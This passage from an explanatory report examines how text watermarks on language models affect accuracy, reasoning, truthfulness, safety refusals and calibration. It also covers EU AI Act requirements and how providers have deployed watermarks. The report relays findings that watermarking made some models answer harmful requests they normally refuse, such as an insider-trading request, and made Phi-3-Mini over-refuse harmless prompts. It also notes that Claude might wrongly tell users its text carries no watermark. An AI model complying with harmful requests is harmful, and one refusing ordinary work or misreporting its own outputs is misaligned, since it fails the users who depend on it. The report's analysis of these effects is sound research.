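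At the settings that do preserve the distribution, accuracy was close to what the theory predicts. Across the six language models in the main benchmark, the average change was +0.2 points with SynthID-Text, −0.2 with Gumbel-max and −1.3 with DiPmark. But Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.3 points with Gumbel-max and 5.6 with DiPmark, both more than the 2.8-point margin of error for two independent scores of this size. Each figure comes from one key, and given the variation between keys that Sander and colleagues found, an unlucky key could account for much of these losses.

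The researchers also attribute DiPmark's effect on reasoning to the use of a fixed key. On Phi-4, the share of right answers with faulty reasoning rose by a statistically significant 3.6 points. The theory allows such a rise with one key, but not on average over many keys. The same measure rose by 1.0 to 3.6 points on all seven language models in the audit, which hints at a small real effect. On the image questions, it rose on three models and fell on four, which doesn't suggest one. Only repeating the audit with more keys can show whether the effect is real.

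Some of the audit's figures also differ from those in the main benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B with SynthID-Text, the audit reports an accuracy loss of 2.0 points, but the benchmark shows a loss of 24.4 points at the weakest setting that reached 99% detection. The audit probably used a weaker watermark for that model than the stated rule required. The result for Phi-4 doesn't have this problem, because confident errors rose similarly in the tests that varied the watermark's strength.

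### One word that turns a diagnosis

Rieff and colleagues suspected that much of the harm starts at a single token that settles how the model reads the evidence. They tested this on Qwen-3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model, using three image questions. In one question, a five-year-old boy has blood in his urine and swelling after a skin infection, which points to a kidney inflammation that can follow streptococcal disease. The researchers started the model's answer with a sentence describing signs of a different kidney disease, then had the model continue it 200 times with varying keys.

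Without a watermark, the misleading sentence lowered accuracy only from 64.0% to 60.7%, because the model usually went back to the boy's history and recovered. With the perplexity-limited watermark, accuracy was 43.5%. In another question, a helpful opening sentence raised accuracy from 35.3% to 53.3%, and KGW with δ at 3 lowered it to 38.0%.

The researchers conclude that watermarks amplify misleading cues and suppress helpful ones. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because they report no results for watermarked answers without the added sentence. The watermark may simply have made the model worse at these three questions. On the third question, the misleading sentence barely changed the unwatermarked model's score (30.2% without it, 30.7% with it), yet KGW with δ at 1 cut the score to 14.5%. That looks more like damage from the watermark alone. An unlucky key can't explain these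 losses, since the keys varied, but the losses are consistent with the theory because both watermarks are distortionary.

### Watermarking the working

A reasoning model writes far more text in which a watermark can cause such a wrong turn. Rieff and colleagues compared two ways of applying KGW to four reasoning models. One marked everything the model wrote, including its working, and the other marked only the final answer. The table shows how the average length of the whole output changed.

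| Model | Everything marked, δ = 1 | Everything marked, δ = 3 | Everything marked, δ = 5 | Only the answer marked, δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +2% | +29% | +69% | −2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +4% | +27% | +56% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | +4% | +20% | +45% | +1% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0% | +13% | +36% | +4% |

The extra length was mostly repetition. In one case, the unmarked model identified a patient's low vitamin D and normal calcium and moved on to a diagnosis, while the marked model kept checking whether the calcium was normal. The judge also found less precise terminology in the marked reasoning, although the final diagnosis usually stayed the same. The exception was Qwen-3.5-27B, whose accuracy dropped from 94.6% to 77.1% with δ at 5. When the watermark covered only the answer, its accuracy was 94.1%.

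Marking only the answer left the quality of all four models close to that of the unmarked versions, which is consistent with the idea behind ReasonMark. It reduced detection only slightly for most of them. With δ at 5, the detector caught 97% to 99% of the answers from three models and 92% from the 70-billion-parameter one.

The judge rated 50.9% of the smallest model's unmarked responses as potentially harmful to a patient, compared with 63.7% of its fully marked responses. The real increase is probably smaller than 12.8 points, because the judge rated the marked responses individually but saw each unmarked response next to a marked one, which may have made the unmarked response look better. The judge also individually rated responses with only the answer marked, and found 55.7% of them potentially harmful.

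All of these results are for KGW, mostly at high strength. The only comparable figure for a distribution-preserving watermark is the 16% increase in reasoning length that Sander and colleagues saw with TextSeal.

### Copying facts from a supplied text

*Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could repeat facts they were given, whereas medical exams test what a model remembers. Many business chatbots also work from supplied facts, using software that retrieves a relevant passage and puts it in the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, 250 each on numbers, dates, identifiers such as names and codes, and descriptive facts. Each model answered every question with and without a watermark.

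The net loss is the share of answers that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right. The subtraction is needed because some answers would change between any two runs. With TextSeal, 7.7% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.8% went from wrong to right, a net loss of 3.9 percentage points. Counting only the answers that became wrong would have made the loss look about twice as large.

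The table shows the net loss in percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B, at three detection rates with 1% false positives. The last two columns add the researchers' proposed repairs.

| Watermark | 50% detected | 90% detected | 98% detected | 90%, token repair | 90%, both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| KGW | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
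| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

KGW damaged numbers and dates most. One passage gave a patient's glucose range as 145–162 mg/dL, with a peak of 210 and a low of 78. A watermarked answer reported 145–160, a peak of 200–210 and a low of 73, and nothing in its wording would alert a reader to the errors. In a legal example, the SynthID-style watermark changed the case name "Doe v. Smith" to "Doe v. Smithson", and the wrong sentence had a lower perplexity than the right one.

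SWEET did slightly worse than KGW even though it leaves predictable tokens unwatermarked. Many of the tokens that carried facts had entropy above its threshold, so it watermarked them. A model can split its probability among several ways to begin a date even when the passage allows only one date.

Ye and colleagues trace the errors to two causes. They split the change in any token's score into two parts:

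change in score = the watermark's effect at this token + the effect of the different words before it.

Suppose the passage gives the date of a meeting as May 12. When the model reaches the date, KGW may add its bonus to "21" and not to "12", which can directly cause an error. The watermark may also have changed "meeting" to "session" earlier in the sentence, so the model computes its scores from a slightly different text. The researchers call this drift and argue that it makes the model pay less attention to the passage.

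Attention here means the weight a language model gives each earlier token, which determines how much that token contributes to the next prediction. The researchers added up the weights on the tokens in the passage that held the answer. To isolate drift, they switched the watermark off wherever the next token was a fact. The total still fell as the watermark on the rest of the text became stronger. It fell further when the same question came last in a list of three instead of first, while position mattered much less in unmarked text.

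One repair addresses the direct cause by listing the tokens that make up names, dates and numbers in the passage, and having the watermark leave their scores unchanged. With KGW, this cut the net loss from 12.9 to 2.4 points, even after the researchers strengthened the watermark elsewhere to restore 90% detection. Under the paper's formula, though, a wrong green token that isn't on the list keeps its bonus, so the protected fact is always at the same disadvantage as a red token. The repair may work as well as it does because many wrong numbers consist of the same digits as the right ones, so they lose their bonus too.

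The other repair addresses drift by adding a small amount to the attention scores of the tokens that hold the facts. The amount depends on the position in the answer and the strength of the watermark so far. Together, the two repairs reduced KGW's loss to 0.9 points. Attention repair needs access to the model's internals, which a provider has and a customer usually doesn't. It also can't correct text that has already gone badly wrong. In a garbled version of the glucose answer, the repaired model's output contained the correct range, followed by the claim that the other value "was not listed", though it was in the passage.

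### A loss that the theory rules out

The losses for KGW and SWEET are unsurprising because unmarked answers had a perplexity of only 1.45. The model was nearly certain of most tokens, and a green-list watermark has to be very strong to be detectable in such text. At a 90% detection rate, KGW raised the perplexity to 12.98.

The losses for the distribution-preserving schemes need another explanation. If Gumbel-max gives every token its original probability on average over keys, the right date should appear as often as it does without the watermark. Drift can't explain the losses either, because a second unwatermarked run would replace "meeting" with "session" just as often and drift just as much.

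One unlucky key probably isn't responsible. Ye and colleagues don't state how many keys they used, and a single key could plausibly produce a loss of 2.7 points. But a key should help as often as it hurts, and at 90% detection, accuracy fell in all eleven combinations of a nominally distribution-preserving scheme and a model. These covered five schemes and three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B). The models' vocabularies differ, so the same key would assign them unrelated numbers. Repetition loops are also an unlikely cause, because the software blocked any repeated run of three tokens.

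The most likely cause is how the researchers adjusted the watermark's strength. Plain Gumbel-max has no strength setting, yet the paper reports results for it at three detection rates without stating what changed between them. Raising the temperature or giving the keyed numbers extra weight would increase both detection and mistakes, while longer answers would increase detection without causing more mistakes. The paper lists a temperature of 0.7 for all runs unless an experiment "explicitly varies watermark strength or detectability", so these tests may have used a different temperature.

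A rough calculation also supports this. At a perplexity of 1.45, each token raises the Gumbel-max detection score by at most about 0.37 more than chance would, so the plain scheme would need at least about 100 tokens to catch 90% of answers. The glucose answers printed in the paper are well under 100 tokens long. The "SynthID-style" watermark raises similar doubts, since the researchers don't report whether more than two candidates took part in each match.

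The losses also grow as the watermark becomes easier to detect, from 0.5 to 2.7 to 4.8 points for the SynthID-style scheme, and all six watermarks reduced the average attention to the passage. Neither effect would appear if a scheme preserved the distribution at every strength, so the paper's measurements suggest that its supposedly distribution-preserving schemes did not preserve the distribution when tested.

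The paper's 95% confidence interval for Unbiased, an early distribution-preserving scheme, also looks too narrow. It runs from 3.1 to 3.9 points around a reported loss of 3.6. With 7.1% of 1,000 answers getting worse and 3.5% getting better, the margin should be about 2 points on either side. The interval for TextSeal, from 1.8 to 5.8 around a loss of 3.9, has the expected width.

Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Corrupt the Fact*, found no advantage for the distribution-preserving watermarks Unbiased and DiPmark in a similar test. They measured the share of names and numbers in a reference answer that were wrong or missing in the model's answer. On 50 questions with Llama 3.1 8B, this share was 1.5% without a watermark, 15.4% with KGW, 16.2% with Unbiased and 14.5% with DiPmark. One watermarked answer dated a rocket launch to 2018 instead of 2023.

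The watermark can't have been the only difference between those runs. On the paper's larger set of 300 questions, a score for word overlap with the reference fell from 54.5 to about 15 for both distribution-preserving schemes, while perplexity dropped by half. These schemes change only the source of random numbers, which would not affect the average answer that way. The marked answers may have been much longer or shorter, or come from a different prompt, and the measure of corrupted facts includes any fact an answer leaves out. Huang and colleagues also ran each test only once. To reduce errors, they put every name from the source documents on the green list, so that the watermark favours the facts. Together with an instruction to preserve key facts, this lowered the error rate from 14.7% to 5.6% for the watermark they built it on.

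### Small models and large ones

None of these studies tested Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT, because outsiders can't add a watermark to a model they reach only through a company's servers. Rieff and colleagues acknowledge that proprietary models, which are often much larger, may react differently.

Size alone did not reliably protect a model's accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B kept its accuracy under all five watermarks, but two medical models of the same size each lost a good deal of accuracy under at least one. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 13.7 points with KGW and the 8-billion one lost 12.9. General training seems to have helped more than size. In a spot check of two image models, with only five answers per setting, a clinician judged many of Lingshu-7B's heavily watermarked answers unusable, while those of Gemma-4-31B, a newer general-purpose model, were mostly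 as acceptable as its unwatermarked ones.

A frontier model would probably make fewer mistakes than these models at the same watermark setting, since it more often gives the right word a high probability. That also makes the watermark harder to detect. On Llama-3.1-70B, even six candidates per match raised SynthID-Text's detection rate only to 93.4%, though accuracy barely fell, from 91.0% to 90.3%. Under the perplexity-limited watermark, the share of the model's correct answers with faulty reasoning nearly doubled, from 8.1% to 15.6%, while accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

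## Truthfulness, refusals and calibration

Once a language model can write fluently, its developers train it further to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid repeating popular falsehoods. This alignment training changes the model's probabilities so that, for example, the opening words of a refusal become very likely after a request for malware. A watermark that shifts the probabilities again might undo some of the training.

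The main test of this is *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, by Apurv Verma, NhatHai Phan and Shubhendu Trivedi. They ran four small chat models (Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) at a temperature of 1 with KGW, with Gumbel-max and without a watermark.

### Truthful answers and refusals

The researchers measured honesty with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 5 by comparing it with lists of correct and incorrect answers. All four models scored lower with either watermark, and KGW lowered scores more than Gumbel-max did. The paper shows these scores only in a plot, without exact figures. A lower score does not necessarily mean that the model wrote something false, because an answer that is true but could be more precise gets 4 points.

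Among three larger models, Mistral-Small-24B scored much lower on truthfulness with the watermark, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B scored about the same as without it. But in a separate comparison of four Qwen2.5 models, the paper reports lower truthfulness at every size, including 14 billion parameters.

To test safety, Verma and colleagues used 3,819 harmful prompts. They added 680 harmless ones that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). A model that refuses these is too cautious. The table shows the reported changes from the model without a watermark.

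| Model | Harmless prompts refused, KGW | Harmless prompts refused, Gumbel-max | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +14.2% | +43.5% | fewer |
| Qwen2-7B | −7.0% | −9.1% | +1.2% with KGW, +3.9% with Gumbel-max |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | about 0.4% | about 0.4% | more |

Phi-3-Mini refused more requests of every kind when watermarked, which is the only reason it looked safer. The other three models became less safe. In the worst case, the number of answers that could cause economic harm rose by about 200. Llama-3.1-8B refused a request for help with insider trading when unmarked, but with KGW it answered by proposing to treat the request "as a thought experiment".

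The paper doesn't make clear whether its percentages are shares of all prompts or relative changes. The difference is large for Phi-3-Mini, which refused roughly 100 of the 680 harmless prompts without a watermark. A rise of 43.5% could therefore mean about 296 more refusals or about 44. The 14.2% for KGW could mean 97 or 14, and two independent runs could easily differ by 14 by chance.

The damage also depended on temperature. The researchers scored answers to 1,024 other prompts with a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to rate answers. Watermarking noticeably lowered the scores at temperatures above 0.6, and the drop shrank as the temperature fell towards 0.2. Many chatbots run at about 0.7, where the harm should be smaller than in the main tests. With KGW, a larger δ also lowered the scores.

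### How a key could change a refusal

KGW can weaken a refusal directly. Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful prompt with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and one word is green and the other red. With δ at 2, the probability of "Sorry" becomes 98.5% if it is green and 55% if it is red, or 77% on average. The average probability of "Sure" therefore rises from 10% to 23%, and a model that has begun with "Sure" will often go on to comply. Verma and colleagues cite earlier work by Qi and others arguing that safety training affects only the first few tokens of an answer.

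The results for Gumbel-max are harder to explain, because it preserves the model's probabilities on average over keys. The paper attributes them to the watermark restricting the randomness of the draw, which changes the path an answer takes and so the model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues similarly argue that a watermarked answer can stray from the narrow path that exact facts require.

But an ordinary random draw sends answers down bad paths just as often, so a different path can't account for an average loss.

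A fixed key can explain a loss in one experiment. The same few formatting tokens usually come just before a chatbot's answer, so they may fill the watermark's window, and "Sorry" and "Sure" would then get the same keyed numbers for every prompt. If "Sorry" gets 0.5 and "Sure" gets 0.95, Gumbel-max picks "Sorry" only when the model gives it a probability above 93%. The model would then comply with every harmful request that it normally refuses nine times in ten. If the numbers are swapped, it refuses whenever "Sorry" has a probability above 7%, so it would refuse many harmless questions.

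This would explain why the watermark made one model overcautious and others reckless, since models with different vocabularies get unrelated keyed numbers. It also means that thousands of prompts provide less evidence than they seem to, because the same chance effect on the first word can influence all the responses. The fall in truthfulness on all four models is harder to attribute to chance. If each model had an even chance of a lucky or unlucky key, all four would be unlucky one time in sixteen. Verma and colleagues report a single result for each model and watermark, and only repeating the tests with many keys would show whether Gumbel-max causes a loss that persists across keys.

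### Keeping the best of several answers

The paper also proposes a repair called Alignment Resampling. The software generates two to four marked answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. With two answers, the models largely recovered their original truthfulness and safety, and with four they matched or beat the unmarked models on truthfulness. A second reward model gave similar results, except that Phi-3-Mini with KGW still refused slightly too often.

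If the reward scores of answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then keeping the best of n raises the expected score by at least

σ × √(ln n / (π × ln 2)).

This is 0.56σ for two answers and 0.80σ for four. The gain grows slowly after that, while the cost rises in proportion to n.

The formula isn't specific to watermarks, so an unmarked model whose answers vary as much would gain just as much from the same selection. But the paper compares the best of two or four marked answers with a single unmarked one, and gives no results for an unmarked model with the same number of attempts. The experiment shows that a provider can make up for the loss with extra computing, though the same computing could produce even better answers without the watermark.

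When the researchers kept the answer with the lowest perplexity instead, the reward didn't improve with KGW and barely improved with Gumbel-max. They take this as evidence that watermarks harm alignment separately from fluency. The result shows that perplexity is a poor guide to safety, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that KGW makes unlikely words more common, much as a higher temperature does.

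Plain Gumbel-max can't use the repair, because its answers under one key are all the same. Verma and colleagues therefore replace it with what amounts to GumbelSoft at a temperature of 1, which distorts the model's probabilities. By the paper's calculation, a word with a probability of 0.9 falls to about 0.816. Raising the temperature from 1 to nearly 1.5 would lower that word's probability by the same amount. A word with a probability of 0.99 falls to 0.963, slightly below its average under KGW with δ at 2. The repair thus gives up the main advantage of Gumbel-max and relies on the reward model to filter out the extra mistakes.

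Generating two answers doubles the computing needed to write the text. The response time less than doubles, because a server can generate both answers at once and process the prompt only once, and the reward model needs one pass over each finished answer. But a chatbot that normally displays words as it writes them would have to wait until both answers were complete before displaying anything.

The repair barely reduced detection. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of marked texts that the detector missed went from 6.5% to 6.4% with KGW and from 2.5% to 3.3% with Gumbel-max. However, the false positive rate in this test was 5.9%, far too high to justify accusing anyone, and the paper doesn't report how the repair affects detection at a stricter threshold.

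### What happens to a 70% "yes"

A truthful model's output should also indicate when an answer is uncertain. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

Suppose a model is answering a yes-or-no question and gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. KGW with δ at 2 changes nothing if both words have the same colour. If "yes" is green and "no" is red, the probability of "yes" becomes

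(0.7 × 7.39) / (0.7 × 7.39 + 0.3) = 0.945,

and if the colours are reversed it becomes

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 7.39) = 0.240.

The table compares this with other rules.

| Rule | "Yes", when the key favours it | "Yes", when the key favours "no" | Average over keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| KGW, δ = 2, opposite colours | 94% | 24% | 59% |
| SynthID-Text, one round, two candidates per match | 91% | 49% | 70% |
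| SynthID-Text, one round, three candidates per match | 97% | 34% | 66% |
| Gumbel-max | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Gumbel-max averages 70% because it picks "yes" under 70% of keys. In the other marked rows, each word is equally likely to be favoured. The two-candidate tournament adds 21 points to "yes" under one scoring and subtracts 21 under the opposite scoring. KGW adds 24 points when it favours "yes" and subtracts 46 when it favours the other word, so on average a fairly confident model behaves as if it were less sure.

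KGW's average shift depends on the probability the model gave the answer before watermarking. *Watermarkability* (2026) makes the more general point that the effect of a bonus depends on the probability the favoured tokens already have. With opposite colours, the average shift is zero for an answer at 50%, about 11 points at 70%, 13 points at 90% and 2.5 points at 99%. It is therefore largest for answers with a high but not near-certain probability, where an accurate measure of uncertainty is most useful.

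The effect of watermarking on calibration depends on how someone measures the model's confidence. A common method, used in *FIRST* (2024), is to look up the probability of a single answer token, such as A, B, C or D. The neural network computes this probability before the watermark acts, so a provider that reports it from that point will report the same value as it would without the watermark.

If the provider reports the probability after the watermark has acted, the number is misleading. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 70% of such questions. Under KGW, a key that favours "yes" gives 94% confidence in an answer that is right 70% of the time, and a key that favours "no" gives 76% confidence in an answer that is right 30% of the time. Gumbel-max would give 100% confidence in every answer, but averaged over keys, those answers would be right only 58% of the time. Preserving the average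 over keys doesn't help, because the user sees the number produced by one key.

A model can also state its confidence in words, and the watermark then affects the stated confidence itself. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) used stated confidence to compare models. Suppose a model would write "90%" with a probability of 0.7 and "50%" with a probability of 0.3, for an average of 78%. If KGW gives the two numbers opposite colours, the average becomes 88% under a key that favours "90%" and 60% under a key that favours "50%", or 74% across the two keys. If every answer ends with the same phrase, such as "My confidence is", the same key shifts the number in the same direction on every question. A distribution-preserving watermark keeps the average at 78% over many keys, but a fixed key could still shift the stated number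 up or down for as long as the provider uses it.

People who can't see a model's probabilities have to ask a question many times and count the answers to estimate its confidence, as *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) did with ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2. Trivia tests by Guo and colleagues showed that repeated answers under one watermark key can agree even when the model is guessing.

No published study appears to have measured calibration error with and without a watermark. In the standard measure, which *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes, researchers group answers by confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A test of watermarks would need questions that are hard enough for the model, because a model that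 is always confident and nearly always right scores well even if its confidence would not fall on questions it is likely to get wrong.

The nearest evidence on calibration comes from the medical audit by Rieff and colleagues, in which a judge model counted answers with confidently stated errors. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of such answers rose from 35.3% to 38.3% with KGW and to 43.4% with strengthened Gumbel-max. On Llama-3.1-70B, it rose from 6.9% to 8.7% with KGW but fell to 6.4% with strengthened Gumbel-max. With DiPmark, the only watermark in the audit that always preserved the distribution, it fell by 0.7 percentage points on the smaller model and rose by 1.4 on the larger. These figures can't separate poor calibration from more frequent mistakes, because a model that makes more errors at the same level of confidence also makes more confident errors. They also leave out hedged errors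 and confident correct answers.

### Is a hidden watermark honest towards users?

A provider could be less than open about using a watermark even if the watermark left every answer as truthful as before. Anthropic first described its plan in a help article on 10 August 2026. The Register, a technology news site, reported it the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). Android Authority wrote in the headline of *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) that the watermark would "follow you around". Anthropic published its longer explanation on 14 August.

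In Anthropic's favour, it has told users that the watermark exists, why it is there, which family of methods it uses and what a detector can conclude. Its help page lists the models that carry the watermark and warns that text from some older models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, may not carry it reliably if a developer changes the temperature. Keeping a secret in this way is different from deceiving users. Someone who asks Claude about a contract doesn't form a false belief about the contract because a keyed number helped pick the synonyms. The pattern has to be invisible to avoid spoiling the text, and the key has to stay private because anyone who had it could forge the watermark.

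The people who later read the text also deserve honesty, and a watermark can help them find out that a machine probably wrote it.

The objection is that general disclosure gives users little to act on. A help page informs only those who read it. Users can't see the pattern in their own text, and without a detection service they can't check whether a particular passage carries it. Anthropic also applies the watermark worldwide, although the rule is European, because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark by region.

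The watermark may also reveal more than the user is obliged to. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that laws generally don't require people to disclose every use of AI, but an employee with no such duty may still hand in a report that a detector can link to Claude. Anthropic states that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. If a woman writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English, the whole translation will therefore be marked, though every idea in it is hers. Anthropic says that a watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, but an employer or teacher who runs the detector may not know that.

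Being candid also means describing the watermark's effects accurately, and Anthropic claims too much in its explanation. It says the watermark "isn't applied" where an exact output is required, but the software can't tell when that is the case. It also doesn't mention that answers may vary less from one another, though it could have done so with little harm to itself.

An Anthropic engineer confirmed that Claude is not aware of the watermark, according to The AI Report. This follows from the design, because the watermark acts outside the neural network. If a user asks whether a reply is watermarked, Claude can answer only from its training or from instructions Anthropic gives it. Anthropic is adding the watermark to models it released before August 2026. Without such instructions, one of these models could mistakenly tell a user that its text carries no watermark.

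## What the law requires and what deployed watermarks cost

Anthropic and OpenAI watermark text because of the EU AI Act, so the law may determine how strong their watermarks have to be. In the medical tests by Rieff and colleagues, the worst damage came from settings strong enough for the detector to catch 99% of answers. If the law required a rate that high on every kind of text, it would push providers towards those settings. If the law allows weaker detection, providers can keep to watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities on average over keys.

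### Article 50(2) and its limits

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The European Commission explains that their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". Providers may take into account the limitations of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

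Article 50 puts no number on any of these terms, so the article itself sets no minimum detection rate, and it sets no standard for the quality of the marked text. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the Commission, lists text quality among the properties that the article does not mention as requirements. The study also concludes that no existing technique meets all the legal requirements on its own, so the article's wording about feasibility matters in practice.

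The law's wording leaves room for dispute. A distribution-preserving watermark has to miss most answers that the model could hardly have phrased differently. A provider could detect more of them by distorting the model's probabilities, so a higher detection rate is technically feasible in a narrow sense. But distortion can make answers less accurate, and it is unclear whether a regulator would count that as a cost that excuses weaker detection. The provider would have a good argument, since a rule meant to protect the public from deception should not require more false answers.

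The Act also exempts AI that only assists a person. Puccetti points out that nobody has defined an assistive purpose, and suggests that it may cover standard editing and grammar corrections to human-written text. This exception is hard to apply to watermarking, because the software that draws the words works the same way whether the user asked for an essay or a grammar correction. Anthropic applies its watermark to all text from supported models, though a lightly edited text carries little of it.

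The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a guide by the law firm Freshfields.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted a more detailed code of practice for providers, which came out on 10 June 2026. Signing it is voluntary, and it adds no obligations to those in the Act, according to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies that sign can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply with the Act. Others have to convince the national market surveillance authorities that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

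For most content, the Code in practice requires at least two layers of marking, such as a watermark and signed metadata. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so one layer is enough. Providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and may leave shorter text unmarked. Neither Freshfields' summary of the Code nor the Commission's pages about it mention a minimum detection rate or a limit on quality loss.

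The 200-token threshold spares providers the demand behind the large losses in *WaterBench*, which was to make answers of only a few words detectable.

The threshold won't keep watermarks out of short answers, however, because the software draws the first word before anyone knows how long the answer will be. It could start marking at token 201, but then a 250-token answer would contain only 50 marked tokens. The simplest solution is to mark everything from the first word, as Anthropic does.

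Length is also a poor measure of how much choice a model has in wording a text. A 300-token calculation is over the threshold, but nearly every token in it may be certain. In such cases a provider has to rely on the feasibility clause.

Another part of the Code could create pressure for stronger watermarks. By 2 February 2027, signatories have to make their detectors interoperable, so that people can check a text without trying each provider's detector in turn. One of the options that Freshfields lists is a shared detection service. Puccetti describes a service of this kind that would send the text to every participating provider. If ten providers each tested it at a false positive rate of 1%, an unmarked text would have a

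1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

chance of setting off at least one detector. To bring this down to about 1%, each detector would have to work at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would then miss more marked texts unless the provider strengthened the watermark or waited for longer passages. A service that could tell which provider's detector to use would avoid the problem.

### The Commission's study of text quality

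Puccetti's study is the closest thing to an official view on whether watermarks make text worse. The European Commission ordered it, along with one study on audio and another on images and video, to provide technical evidence for the Code (European Commission, *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*, 2026). Puccetti finished the study in January 2026, and the Commission published it in May with a notice that the views are the author's own.

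The study concludes that marking methods "do not significantly lower the text quality", a judgement based on earlier research rather than a new experiment. Puccetti rates each type of method on a five-level scale: disruptive, strong impact, sensitive impact, mild impact and distribution preserving. Watermarking gets "mild impact", meaning it affects the output in a way human readers can't perceive. Metadata gets the top rating because it doesn't change the words.

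The rating covers all watermarks together, from green lists to Gumbel-max. Puccetti explains that watermarks are "not necessarily" distribution preserving. That is true of the group, but we can learn little from it about the particular versions that companies use. A watermark that produced the kind of error that worried the medical researchers could also still meet the definition of a mild impact, because most readers wouldn't notice that "pentaprazole" isn't a drug.

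Puccetti proposes that providers publish the average change in likelihood between marked and unmarked text, instead of setting a limit on lost quality. This amounts to reporting perplexity, which would reveal a watermark that badly distorts the text but was a poor guide to medical errors.

The study's recommendations are more cautious than its rating. For sensitive content, such as medical documents written by AI, Puccetti suggests using metadata instead of a watermark. Metadata wouldn't affect the wording, but it works only for files that can carry it, and anyone can remove it by copying the text.

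### Three ways of complying

Google was the first large provider to watermark text. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), Google has marked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, two years before the law required watermarking. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their watermarks after the requirement took effect, and their policies differ on which users receive marked text.

| Product | Whose text carries the watermark | Method | Evidence on quality |
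|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Users of Google's consumer products | SynthID-Text with two candidates per match | Ratings in a live test of about 20 million responses, and a smaller side-by-side comparison |
| Claude | Everyone who uses a supported model | A version of SynthID-Text | Anthropic's statement about its internal tests |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Eligible users in the EU | textGrain | OpenAI's benchmark tests |
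| OpenAI's API | Customers who turn it on | textGrain | OpenAI's benchmark tests |

Anthropic's policy is the broadest. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark also covers text that customers get from Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. *Watermarks Without Verification* adds that users cannot turn it off. A hospital in Canada that builds software on a supported Claude model therefore gets watermarked text even if no European reads it.

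On 5 October, OpenAI announced its own plans in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), describing text watermarks as "early technologies with significant limitations". Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports that the watermark would reach EU users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, over the following weeks, on both free and paid plans. Companies that build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

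This lets a customer with a sensitive product test the watermark before using it, or comply by other means. It also shows that a provider can at least roughly limit a watermark by region. The method leaves gaps because someone outside the EU can write a text with ChatGPT and publish it in France.

Both companies restrict access to their detectors. OpenAI opens its detector to researchers and expert organisations it has approved, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic offers a private preview to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, some other groups and selected business customers.

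By the end of the transition period on 2 December, Anthropic had extended the watermark to many of its older models. In early December its help page listed 19 models, going back to Claude Opus 3, and included the warning about changed sampling settings for six of them. Mistral, a French AI company that had also signed the Code, published a new watermark design on 2 December.

### How textGrain works and what it detects

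*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, gives an explanation of textGrain by Xiang Li, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania and first author of OpenAI's technical report on the method. Suppose a sentence about the weather can end in "warm" or "cold", and the model gives each word a 50% probability. Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word keeps its 50% probability, so the watermark is distribution-preserving.

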